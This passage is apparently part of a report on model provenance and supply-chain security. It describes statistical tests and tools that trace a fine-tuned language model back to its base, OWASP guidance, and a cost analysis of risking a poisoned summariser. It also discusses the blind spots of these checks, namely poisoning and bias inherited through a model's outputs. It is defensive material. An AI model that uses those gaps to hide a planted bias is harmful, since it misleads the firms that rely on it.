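Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its base. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this resemblance into a statistical test that can give exact error rates.

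One test for whether a model is a fine-tuned copy of another uses the fact that the units in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping units 5 and 9, along with all their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. If two models started training from separate random numbers, unit 5 of one has no reason to resemble unit 5 of the other more than unit 9. In a fine-tuned copy, each unit will still be in its original place.

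The test shuffles the units of one model many times and compares every shuffled version with the other model. If T is the number of shuffled versions, and k is the number at least as similar to the other model as the unshuffled one, then

p-value = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

With 999 shuffles and k = 0, the p-value is 0.001. Two independent models would give a result this low only once in 1,000 tests. To get much smaller p-values without millions of shuffles, Zhu and colleagues match each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and test whether the matches follow the original order.

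They tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, including one in which the descendant had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B. The exact test fails if somebody deliberately rearranges the units, so the researchers developed a second test that first realigns them. The second test has no guaranteed error rate, but it also separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones.

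These tests can show that two models are related without showing which came first. Thakur and Khoury state this limit of their own method, which gives the same score in both directions. A developer who accuses a rival of copying therefore needs other evidence, such as release dates.

A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and one from Alibaba. Huawei denied copying. The figure became persuasive only when compared with those for unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

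Their tool, modelDNA, reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and compares this sample with 37 known base models in about two minutes. In a test on real models with documented origins, it picked the right parent for all 13 descendants and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false alarms could still be almost 3%.

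The tool can also estimate the recipe for a blend of several models. Most methods of blending produce something close to a weighted average, so if y is the sample from the blend and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are samples from its parents,

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, where α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1

modelDNA finds the shares α that fit best. For one published blend made with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, someone has to supply a list of possible parents. If the true parent is missing, the fitted shares may describe more distant ancestors.

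Nikolić and colleagues test for descent without access to the weights, which helps if the summariser runs behind a supplier's online service. They give two models the same random prompts, measure how often both choose the same next token, and compare that rate with the rates for unrelated control models. If the summariser agreed with its supposed base on 60% of prompts and with the closest control on 35%, the difference would be strong evidence of descent, provided there were enough prompts. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. The largest models had only 4 billion parameters, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin.

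For the investment firm, these tests can confirm that a stranger named the right base model, so that the engineer can subtract the right weights. They don't detect poisoning, because a poisoned summariser also descends from the base model and would normally pass.

They can also miss the most important ancestor. If a redistributor trained the summariser on another model's answers, the summariser may have inherited that model's bias but none of its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir state that no method that examines only weights can detect this kind of descent.

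### Security guidance

OWASP's advice combines most of these tools. It tells companies to vet and regularly review their suppliers, use models only from verifiable sources, check hashes and signatures, and keep a bill of materials. It rightly presents hashes and signatures as a way to compensate for weak provenance, since they protect a file without showing how it was made. OWASP also recommends testing a model extensively on its intended task, because an attacker can train a model to do well on published benchmarks.

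OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the full list in August. An SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP reports that the edition includes third-party models, training data and adapters in the supply chain, and lists biased outputs among the possible results of tampering. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that supply-chain risks fell from third place to fourth and poisoning from fourth to fifth, and that the poisoning entry now also covers attacks through fine-tuning.

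Both entries moved down one place because another risk, giving AI systems too much freedom to act, rose from sixth to third, so their lower ranks don't mean that OWASP has found them less serious. Three-quarters of the ranking also comes from a vote by practitioners. The other quarter comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, which are unlikely to contain a bias that nobody noticed.

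### Choosing a summariser

The firm can use an official base model with ordinary instructions, download the stranger's fine-tuned model, or fine-tune the base model itself. Suppose it expects to summarise 150,000 articles over three years, and each poor summary costs $2 of an analyst's time to correct. Auditing the stranger's model would cost $15,000, and fine-tuning its own would require 2,000 new training summaries at $5 each. These figures are invented and exclude the small cost of computing.

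| | Official base | Unknown fine-tune | Own fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that need correction | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| Cost of corrections | $66,000 | $30,000 | $39,000 |
| Cost of audit or training data | $0 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $66,000 | $45,000 | $49,000 |
| Who could have introduced a bias | The base model's developer | The developer, the redistributor and their data sources | The developer and the firm's own writers |

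The stranger's model is $4,000 cheaper than the firm's own, before counting the risk of a planted bias. The developer of the base model could have introduced a bias in all three cases, so that risk doesn't affect the comparison much. If p is the chance that the stranger's model has an additional bias, d is the chance that the audit catches it, and L is the loss if it goes unnoticed, the expected loss is

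p(1 − d)L

If d is again 22% and one bad investment loses $1 million, the expected loss exceeds $4,000 when p is above about 0.5%. The firm can't measure p, but it can ask whether it is at least 99.5% sure that it can trust an anonymous account and everyone who supplied that account's data. If not, the firm should fine-tune the base model itself.

The answer changes if good training data is expensive. If the 2,000 summaries cost $60,000, the firm's own model would cost $99,000, and the official base model would become the cheaper safe choice. The base model costs $21,000 more than the stranger's model, so the firm should prefer it if p is above about 2.7%.

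Better provenance could also make an outside model worth buying. Suppose a news agency that the firm already deals with offers an equally good summariser, signs it, and provides access to the data and an attested record of the training. If this lowers p from 2% to 0.1%, the expected loss falls from $15,600 to $780. The firm could then pay nearly $15,000 more for the agency's model than for the stranger's and still be better off.

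If the firm trains its own model, the engineer should download the base model from the developer's real account, check the signature if there is one, and keep a private copy of that exact version. The firm's analysts should write the training summaries themselves, so that no outside data brings in a bias. The engineer should store the hashes of the base model, the data and the finished summariser together. If someone later finds a problem in the base model, the firm will then know that its summariser is affected.
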